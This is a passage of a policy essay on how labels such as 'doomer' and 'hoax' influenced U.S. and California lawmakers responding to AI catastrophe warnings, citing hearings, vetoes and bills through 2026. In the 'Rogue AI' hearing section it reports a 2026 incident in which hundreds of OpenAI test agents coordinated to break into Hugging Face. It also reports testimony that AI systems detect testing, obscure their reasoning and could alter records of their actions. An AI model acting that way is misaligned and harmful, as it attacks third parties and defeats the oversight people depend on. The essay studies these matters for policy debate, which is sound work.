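The headline's word "panic" fits what legislators said better than what they did. The House had four working days left before the November election, and its Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. Many Democrats spoke of it as something for 2027, and Joe Morelle of New York wanted it to be among the top priorities of the next Congress.

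The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, gave the frankest dismissal. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker said of Coxon, adding that coming forward with "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility". The lawmaker didn't mention Coxon's employer or politics, so the remark does not fit the identity account. It doesn't quite fit the accuracy account either, because the lawmaker judged the prediction by how extreme it was, without mentioning the evidence. Most extreme predictions fail, so this is a sensible first reaction, but it is a poor final judgment when the forecaster has given reasons that can be checked.

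The same lawmaker did not want to do the checking. They supported a select committee because it could "do that work for me", which would make it a waste for personal staff to learn about AI. A member can therefore reject a forecast and still support an institution it inspired.

Several Republicans questioned the companies' financial motives instead. Cruz said he had seen "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking" (trying to get rich through government favors) by giant companies that wanted rules to lock in their dominance. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) also quotes Rick Scott of Florida, who recalled that companies often asked him for regulation when he was governor because they didn't want competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products".

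These senators' suspicion was reasonable when applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is much less convincing when applied to Coxon or Hinton. Scott also said that anyone with a family "shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family". This remark takes the warning at face value and objects to building the technology, although his first remark treated the warning as a sales technique. Budd opposed slowing down because China would not, but he wanted companies to put their engineers to work on safety, thereby conceding that there are safety problems to fix.

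Sanders arranged a private, one-hour briefing for senators of both parties on September 16, with Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026) noted beforehand in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. A senator who distrusted the motives of AI executives could not dismiss these three speakers on the same grounds. Someone who shared Weiss-Blatt's concern about networks could still have objected to Tegmark.

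### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI by September 11, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026). On September 30, the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which he now chaired, held a hearing titled *Rogue AI* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2026). The witnesses were Daniel Kokotajlo; Chris Painter, president of the testing nonprofit METR; Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial machinery from hackers.

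Painter gave new details of the July attack. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the break-in, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Hobbhahn forecast that the leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Gallego asked him how far off AI systems were from communicating in a way people could no longer follow, and he answered, "Minus 12 months". Researchers had seen a model reason partly in something other than English the year before.

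Kokotajlo used the attack on Hugging Face to explain his forecast. He testified that if companies automate AI research, they will run AI swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that carried out the attack. People, who now manage AI workers, would become more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on.

He gave three reasons why people might not notice a dangerous system in time. AI systems increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test may prove little. Researchers have been able to read much of a model's reasoning as it works, but this is becoming harder. The systems are also getting good enough at hacking to alter the records of what they did. The agents in the July attack had received some alignment training, and their scores on alignment tests had looked reasonable.

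Kokotajlo asked for openness and for computing power to be moved away from AI research. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, for six days on its premises, which he compared to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their computing power for AI research, according to recent estimates, and he gave 10 percent as an example of a lower share. A company that made this cut would have four-fifths less computing power for research and could use what it freed up to serve customers, lower its prices or study safety.

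He also proposed a way to settle the accusation that companies call for a slowdown only to get favorable rules. If they mean it, he said, their progress toward automated research will visibly slow. This is a good test because slowing down is costly, so a company that was only advertising would avoid it. A slowdown could have other causes, such as a chip shortage, but a company that kept accelerating would find that hard to excuse.

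The senators accepted that the July attack had happened and debated how to respond. Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their agents cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". Ohm supported strict liability when an agent causes death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. He explained that hacking laws usually require proof of human intent, which is difficult when the hacker is a program.

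China came up repeatedly. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did, and the Michigan Democrat Gary Peters felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Scott said several times that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Gallego doubted that a government that severely restricts the internet would let AI agents run wild. His objection is reasonable, though a government can want control over its AI and still fail to achieve it.

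Neither reporter mentions a senator calling Kokotajlo a doomer, and none of these arguments depended on the label. Hawley had also been interested in liability long before the attack. He raised it in May 2023, and that July he was promoting a bill to let Americans sue AI companies. A forecast may give a legislator a better opportunity to promote a policy they already wanted.

### Who did the labeling in 2023 and 2026

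The invitations changed more than the vocabulary inside the hearing rooms.

| Occasion | Outside speakers | From OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind | Dismissive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing, May 2023 | 3 | 1 | Marcus: "media hype" |
| Hearing, July 2023 | 3 | 1 | no clear example |
| Closed forum, December 2023 | 15 | 2 | Ng: "vastly overhyped fears"; Omaar: "apocalyptic religious language" |
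| Sanders's briefing, September 2026 | 3 planned | 0 | private |
| Hawley's hearing, September 2026 | 5 | 0 | no clear example |

In 2023 the dismissive words came from other guests. Senators of both parties were more likely to use frightening images, such as Hawley's atom bomb, Kennedy's berserk wing and Blumenthal's "bomb in a china shop". By September 2026 some of the dismissals came from senators. Most were from Republicans, who mainly questioned motives, though the anonymous Democrat was also dismissive. Bernie Moreno's letter calling Amodei's approach "alarmist" followed in October.

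Part of this contrast arises because Cruz, Scott and Budd were talking to a reporter in corridors and an elevator, where people are blunter than in a hearing. Nobody has collected comparable interviews from 2023, so senators may have been just as dismissive then.

Congress heard from the people who gave these warnings. Bengio testified and then returned for the forum, Bourgon presented the most pessimistic case in writing, and Kokotajlo had five minutes to speak and attentive questioners. Skeptics were harder to find in September 2026, when neither Sanders nor Hawley invited anyone like Ng or Marcus to argue that the danger was exaggerated. Gaudette came closest to doing so, testifying that AI was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". In his example, an AI tried thousands of passwords against a Mexican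 water utility and failed because the utility had changed the default ones.

Some members heard the warnings and discounted them, but seldom because of the label. Scott sat on Hawley's subcommittee a week after Raw Story published his suspicions, and spent his time on China.

### What the transcripts leave out

Hearing transcripts don't show who wasn't invited or what witnesses left out because it seemed too strange to say. If the fear of sounding like a doomer keeps people quiet, the label could have its largest effect on what never reaches the transcript. Witnesses and congressional staff have published very little about this. No one seems to have described cutting a date or a probability from testimony for fear of ridicule, though anyone who made such a cut would have little reason to disclose it.

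Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 comes closest to a visible case of a witness understating his views to avoid these labels. He had written that superhuman AI might end humanity. A senator misread the sentence as being about jobs, and Altman did not correct him. He may have wanted to avoid sounding absurd, but he may equally have been protecting his company or simply answering the question about jobs. Even when Gary Marcus prompted him, he chose words vague enough to cover anything from fraud to extinction.

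In his five-page statement to the Senate, Bourgon wrote that he had chosen to explain why people should expect to lose control of very capable AI. But the only remark of his that the Washington Examiner printed after the forum was that "even today, there are challenges that need to be addressed", which would have made him seem moderate to its readers. Either he spoke more cautiously to the press than to the Senate, or the reporter picked the mildest thing he said.

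More people probably stay quiet because of their employment than because of ridicule. Kokotajlo told the subcommittee that he had left OpenAI partly to speak more freely about the industry, and Coxon also resigned before giving his warning. Hubinger and Marks spoke out while still employed at Anthropic, so the pressure to stay quiet isn't the same everywhere.

Companies also talk to legislators in ways that leave no transcript. Altman declined Hawley's invitation, which OpenAI said had arrived only the Friday before. OpenAI also said it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. What its representatives said in those meetings about Kokotajlo or the chance of catastrophe is not public.

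## Whether the labels changed bills and executive decisions

Private lobbying leaves little trace, but a governor who vetoes a bill or a president who signs an order usually publishes reasons, which can be compared with what critics had been saying. A label such as "doomer" plausibly influenced a decision if critics used it beforehand, the decision-makers gave it or something close to it as a reason, and cost, lobbying, party interest and jurisdiction (which government or committee has the right to act) don't explain the result just as well.

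Meeting all three conditions would not prove influence, because officials can repeat a popular word to justify a decision they made for other reasons. An insult can also sway officials who would never put it in writing. The second condition needs care because some phrases fall between an insult and an argument. "Doomer" describes a person and gives no reason to vote either way, but someone who calls a risk "hypothetical" is claiming that evidence for it is missing, which others can check.

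### The veto of SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 is the best test case because so many of the letters about it are public. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training an AI model to test whether it could cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down the electric grid, and to take reasonable steps to prevent such harm. Companies would also have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or an imminent threat, according to KQED's *California Blinks* (2024).

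Some opponents attacked the bill's supporters. In July, Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, had responded to a list of the bill's backers with ties to effective altruism (EA) by writing, "EA just doing EA things." An article on the blog From the New World called one sponsor "the Doomer-backed Center for AI Safety" and said the bill served "AI Doom's billionaire donors". Others questioned the danger. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that prominent people in the industry, including many who had raised safety concerns, were dismissing the worries as science fiction. Andrew Ng complained that startups would have to hire lawyers "to guard against purely hypothetical risks".

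Members of Congress criticized the bill more politely. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and said it neglected misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. She argued that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had helped cause mass casualties, that the testing standards the bill relied on did not exist yet, and that developers would stop releasing their models openly if they were liable for other people's misuse. Eight California Democrats in the House repeated the phrase "hypothetical existential risks" in an August 15 letter, Roll Call (2024) reported.

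In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) protested that certain opponents "regularly dismiss bill supporters as 'doomers'" worried about science fiction. He wrote that the bill was about weapons and cyberattacks, whatever people thought of "Terminator" scenarios, and he did not defend forecasts of extinction. Nathan Calvin, who lobbied for the bill at the Center for AI Safety's political arm, told KQED that people could support it without finding "Terminator" scenarios plausible. The label may have had its clearest effect here, by encouraging supporters to leave out their most controversial argument. But they might have done so anyway, since more legislators will support a bill to prevent bioweapon attacks than will accept a forecast about superintelligence.

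Business groups also wrote letters. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. That standard would rule out any precaution against a first catastrophe. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that AI safety rules were critical but objected to the bill's, especially the liability, the duty to check customers' identities and the shutdown requirements. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* argued that the state should regulate the misuse of models, not their development.

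The legislature passed the bill anyway. The state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May. After Wiener softened it in August, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate approved the new version 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Senate opposition grew even though the bill had become milder, so the campaign against it probably won some votes, but it is impossible to tell from the totals which of its arguments won them. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The Senate vote met that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short of the required 54. California legislators had not overridden a governor in more than four decades, so the decision was effectively Gavin Newsom's.

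In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) did not use "doomer", "alarmist" or "science fiction". He agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them, regardless of how people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. This objection implies that the bill overlooked some dangers, which is nearly the opposite of a charge of alarmism.

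| Charge against SB 1047 | Who made it | Counterpart in the veto message |
|---|---|---|
| Its supporters are doomers or effective altruists | Tan; From the New World | None |
| The danger is science fiction | Industry figures, according to KQED | None; Newsom wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" |
| The risks are hypothetical or theoretical | Lofgren; Ng; NetChoice | Rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science" |
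| It regulates models instead of their uses | R Street Institute; Ng | The main objection |
| Liability and shutdown duties are too harsh | California Chamber of Commerce; Lofgren | No mention of liability; a general worry about curtailing innovation |

In the third row, Lofgren and Newsom use the same eight words. Lofgren had written that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used that phrase to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. Newsom also called the bill "well-intentioned" before criticizing it, as Nancy Pelosi had when she called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". That match could easily be chance, but eight consecutive words are less likely to be a coincidence. Whoever drafted Newsom's message may have had Lofgren's letter at hand, although both writers could have taken the phrase from a third document.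 Before the veto, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce on September 17, Newsom had also distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and said that he could not solve for everything.

"Doomer" and "science fiction" therefore fail the second condition, while "hypothetical" passes the first two. Lofgren used "hypothetical" to make an argument about evidence, which was reasonable in 2024, although the governor, a member of her own party, did not accept all of it. Her argument fits the accuracy account better than the identity account.

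The case for influence weakens at the third condition. Newsom's office faced heavy lobbying from both sides during the month he had to decide. According to Astral Codex Ten, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic eventually did too. Lovely reported in *Lies and deception* that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED that officials who couldn't predict the bill's effects may have thought a veto was safer. Newsom also had a national career to consider, and Gary Marcus thought few politicians would stand up to such rich companies.

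Opponents also misdescribed the bill, and these errors may have mattered more than the labels. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists errors about its penalties for perjury, its shutdown rule and the companies it covered. Lofgren, for instance, feared that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer "could pull the plug at any time". Wiener replied that the shutdown duty applied only to models still in the developer's possession. A legislator who believed Lofgren's description had a practical reason to oppose the bill, whatever they thought about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

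### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

On September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener about catastrophic risks from AI. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage such risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes a model escaping its developer's control, which is close to what people called doomers mostly warn about.

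SB 53 had the same author and subject as SB 1047, and insults against doomers had become no rarer, so if contempt for doomers had sunk the first bill, it should have threatened the second. The bills differed more in content, as SB 53 dropped the broad duty to prevent harm and limited fines to $1 million per violation. Wiener also drew on a report about regulating advanced models that Newsom had requested from a group of academics, so the governor could say he now had the evidence he had asked for.

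SB 53 also casts doubt on the reasoning in the veto message. The law still selects models by the computing power used to train them, and it reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom had called selection by size a fundamental weakness in 2024, but he signed a law that uses it a year later. He may have changed his mind or thought the weakness tolerable in a law that mostly requires disclosure. Either way, the cost to companies explains the two decisions better than his views on thresholds do, and much better than the word "doomer" does.

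New York's governor, like California's, accepted a law on catastrophic AI risk once it had become less costly to comply with. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53, with maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

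Assemblyman Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, then ran for Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), made him its first target. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it had announced more than $100 million in funding. Its leaders argued that laws like his would create a patchwork of state rules, cost jobs and help China. Some of the advertising against Bores didn't mention AI safety, and instead attacked the work that his former employer, the software company Palantir, had done for immigration authorities. The super PAC had the money and the incentive to find out what persuades voters, so its choice of arguments suggests that its consultants didn't expect "doomer" to work well in New York.

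### The attempt to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have preempted state AI laws by barring states from enforcing them for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

Supporters of preemption had a strong incentive to portray state legislators as panicking, and they still lost. But few of the winners were arguing about extinction. California Assembly Democrats' *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) mentions risks to children and vulnerable communities. The legislators in that coalition also cited a Supreme Court ruling that the Constitution bars Congress from ordering states not to legislate. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the provision, was worried about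 children and musicians whose voices AI can copy. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia came closest to a forecaster's argument when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

The senators were less united than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had promoted the provision, voted to remove it once its defeat was certain. Concerns about jurisdiction and children's safety are enough to explain the vote without the warnings or the labels.

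The administration tried again on December 11, 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from them. David Sacks, who had promoted the order, was attacking what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" the month before Trump signed it. According to Basu, Sacks said this network included former Biden officials.

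The order does not mention doomers. Its stated reasons are the burden of complying with 50 sets of rules, the harm to startups, and state laws that supposedly force ideological bias into AI models. Sacks had invested in technology companies long before he used the phrase, and he would probably have wanted preemption anyway. His use of the label and his part in the decision may both reflect what he already believed. The phrase could still have helped him persuade other Republicans, because it turned a dispute about state law into one about Democrats and their donors.

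### "Hoax", "super intelligence" and "alarmism"

Trump's dismissals in September 2026 were blunter. On September 10, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, a reporter asked whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. He replied, "No, I don't have any," and added that he was worried about losing to China (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Four days later he wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", in a post reprinted in Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). Basu points out that Trump has also called climate change, the Russia investigation and the cost of living hoaxes. His use of the word therefore can't depend much on the evidence about any of them. Later on September 14, he told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over".

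Trump did ask one reasonable question: why would chief executives seek rules that could cripple their own companies? He found this suspicious, although a request usually deserves to be taken more seriously when it would harm the person making it.

The Trump administration intervened in the industry more forcefully than any state. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The legal site Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). SB 1047, which opponents had called a threat to innovation, would not have required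 a license.

These steps came before the "hoax" posts, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that on September 15, the day after the posts, Josh Hawley said the administration was still doing some informal testing of advanced AI. Hawley wanted to put "a little more process around it". Trump himself had written that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He could consistently reject new laws and the idea of extinction while claiming the authority to control the industry.

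The cabinet was divided too. Raw Story, summarizing a report in The Atlantic, described chief of staff Susie Wiles and treasury secretary Scott Bessent as open to regulation, and commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as wanting the federal government to stay out of the way. Yet Lutnick's department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. Officials' general statements about regulation are evidently a poor guide to what they do when a particular model worries them.

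Raw Story attributes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's break with Anthropic to the company's refusal to drop safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing. That dispute between a supplier and a customer explains the break without any reference to labels, even though the break could look like punishment for predicting doom.

Bessent criticized AI "alarmism" while preparing for one of the dangers that the supposed alarmists had described, which shows that the word is a poor guide to policy. "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership," he told Axios in an interview published on October 3. When the interviewer brought up executives who were asking for regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." But *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) also reported that the United States planned to propose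 a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. Bessent had discussed rogue AI agents with a Chinese vice premier in September.

His complaint about missing solutions was fair to people who offered none, but not to Dario Amodei, who had published three proposed steps three weeks earlier. Those steps may have been self-serving or unworkable, but they were solutions, and the first did not require government action.

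Trump also ordered federal agencies to rename the technology "super intelligence". Senator Bernie Moreno used that name throughout his October 5 letter to Amodei, as Stan noted. The order is odd given the posts, because it gives existing AI the name that forecasters reserve for far more capable systems, and critics had spent years calling such language hype. Trump was presumably praising American technology rather than making a forecast. The new name could still cause practical problems. If agencies call every chatbot a "super intelligence", a law against building superintelligence will need a very careful definition, or its opponents can say that it would ban products people already use.

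### The bills of 2026 and the select committee

Several members of Congress had safety bills ready when the warnings of September arrived.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), House | Make large developers publish safety plans covering catastrophic risk; block state laws on AI development for three years |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), Senate | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control |
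| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), House | Require a "kill switch"; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Bernie Sanders (independent), Senate, and Greg Casar (Democrat), House | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI; create a Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The first three were public by September 15, when Roll Call reported that no safety bill had a critical mass of support. Sanders and Casar announced theirs on September 23, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was also working on a bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not released it.

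Trump's "hoax" posts meet the first condition, because they came before Congress left for the election without acting. They meet the second less clearly. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, came close to Trump's label when he called the fears overstated. But he said he opposed a moratorium because America would "lose our edge to China", and he thought companies could regulate themselves. Tillis rejected the word "hoax" outright, but he still wanted the industry to lead and agreed with Johnson on much of the policy.

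There were several other obstacles. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the short time available and to other priorities. Cruz did not know whether he could get the parties to agree. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed preempting state laws with a weak federal standard, and the preemption clause in the Obernolte–Trahan bill put off some safety advocates. A president's opposition matters because he can veto a bill, but Trump would have had that power even if he had only called the forecasts premature.

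Ruben Gallego's proposal for a select committee on AI fared somewhat better. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for one in the Senate on September 29 (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In the House, Solender had found broad support for the idea, along with private complaints that a new panel would take work from existing committees. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided.

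In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and AI became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. On November 19, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, complaining that the Senate was acting too slowly and that the short-term risk of a catastrophic incident was growing (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted independent evaluation of AI models and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also asked his colleagues to "consider" a select committee and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction.

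*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reported that Van Hollen answered with a plan for a joint committee of both parties and stronger oversight by the existing committees. Senate Democrats were still debating the best approach on November 20, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). The select committee was still only a proposal more than two months after Gallego made it, and the safety bills must start again if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

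The election changed the prospects for these measures far more than any label had. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so the polls don't show how many of these voters were worried about extinction and how many about their electricity bills. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who run a nonprofit on AI policy, want public hearings to replace the closed forums Schumer held in 2023, which would also make it easier to find out which arguments senators heard before they voted.

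### Whether panic produces bad laws

Some critics of the forecasters see an influence in the other direction. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, argue that frightening language about AI leads to harmful laws. They define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. In their account, news outlets compete to publish outlandish claims because catastrophe attracts readers. This coverage puts pressure on politicians, who write rules against whichever harm seems most prominent, and those rules suppress useful innovation, especially in open-source software. Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues accept that AI can do real harm and that many of its critics argue calmly.

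Their best examples come from outside technology. Fear of Japanese people in the United States during the Second World War led to internment camps, and fear of terrorism after September 11, 2001, led to the Patriot Act and domestic spying. The second example is more useful because the attacks really happened. A warning can be accurate and still lead to a bad law, so forecasters can't answer this argument just by being right about AI.

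A weaker example is the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life might end within the century unless a single world government controlled all the major weapons. No such government formed, and humanity survived. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors conclude that countries managed nuclear weapons voluntarily and that AI should be easier to manage. But humanity could have survived even if the risk was substantial, and governments also relied on binding treaties and inspections of nuclear plants.

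The argument should meet the same test as the labels: alarming language should come before a law, legislators should repeat that language, and no other explanation should fit equally well. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues rely partly on the number of bills. State bills rose from over 90 by the middle of 2023 to nearly 600 by April 2024, when Congress had almost 100. This increase meets only the first condition. The release of ChatGPT shortly before, and the many new products legislators had to think about, could also explain it.

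Such totals can be misleading, as California shows. Wiener told Lofgren that the legislature had begun its session with more than 50 bills on AI. He listed nine others that were still pending, on subjects such as deepfakes, discrimination and labels for AI-generated content. Newsom signed 17 AI bills that year, according to KQED, and vetoed the one about catastrophe. If panic about extinction had been driving legislation or crowding out other concerns, one would expect the catastrophe bill to have become law and most of the others to have failed.

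The primer also exaggerates how frightened Senator John Kennedy was. It says he wanted deliberations to begin from the assumption that AI wants to kill us, but his hypothetical at the May 2023 hearing was about reckless people misusing AI.

A British decision supports them better. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in 2023 that his government was looking very carefully at the one-sentence statement on extinction. Within weeks the government had chosen Ian Hogarth to lead its new AI taskforce. In an essay on "God-like AI", Hogarth had proposed confining the most powerful research to a secure facility and making such research illegal elsewhere. The taskforce grew into an institute that tests models, but Britain did not adopt the ban. The warnings seem to have influenced whom the government appointed and what it studied, without producing the sweeping controls predicted in the primer.

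SB 53 and the RAISE Act also fit the first half of the argument, because laws about catastrophic AI risk are hard to explain without the people who spent years warning about it. They fit the second half less well, because legislators and governors removed the most demanding provisions before either bill became law. A critic could reply that the bills became mild only because people fought the panic, and that may be right about SB 1047. But it means existing institutions could resist the pressure, which makes the comparison with wartime internment seem strained.

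The restrictions of June 2026 are the hardest case to explain both for people who think panic causes heavy regulation and for people who think ridicule prevents it. The strongest intervention came from an administration that scorns predictions of doom, which took two leading models off the market for more than two weeks. Congress passed nothing before the election, even though members of both parties were using apocalyptic language by September. Officials may respond to what a particular model can do, such as break into computers, and treat extinction as a separate subject that they take less seriously.

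The next Congress may be a harder test for the technopanic argument. A ban on recursive self-improvement would be much stricter than anything in SB 53, and Hickenlooper raised it in a letter that also warned of war, blackouts and terrorism. If Democrats pass such a ban mainly by describing those dangers, without evidence that the ban would reduce them, Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors will have an example of technopanic producing a law, which they lacked in 2024.
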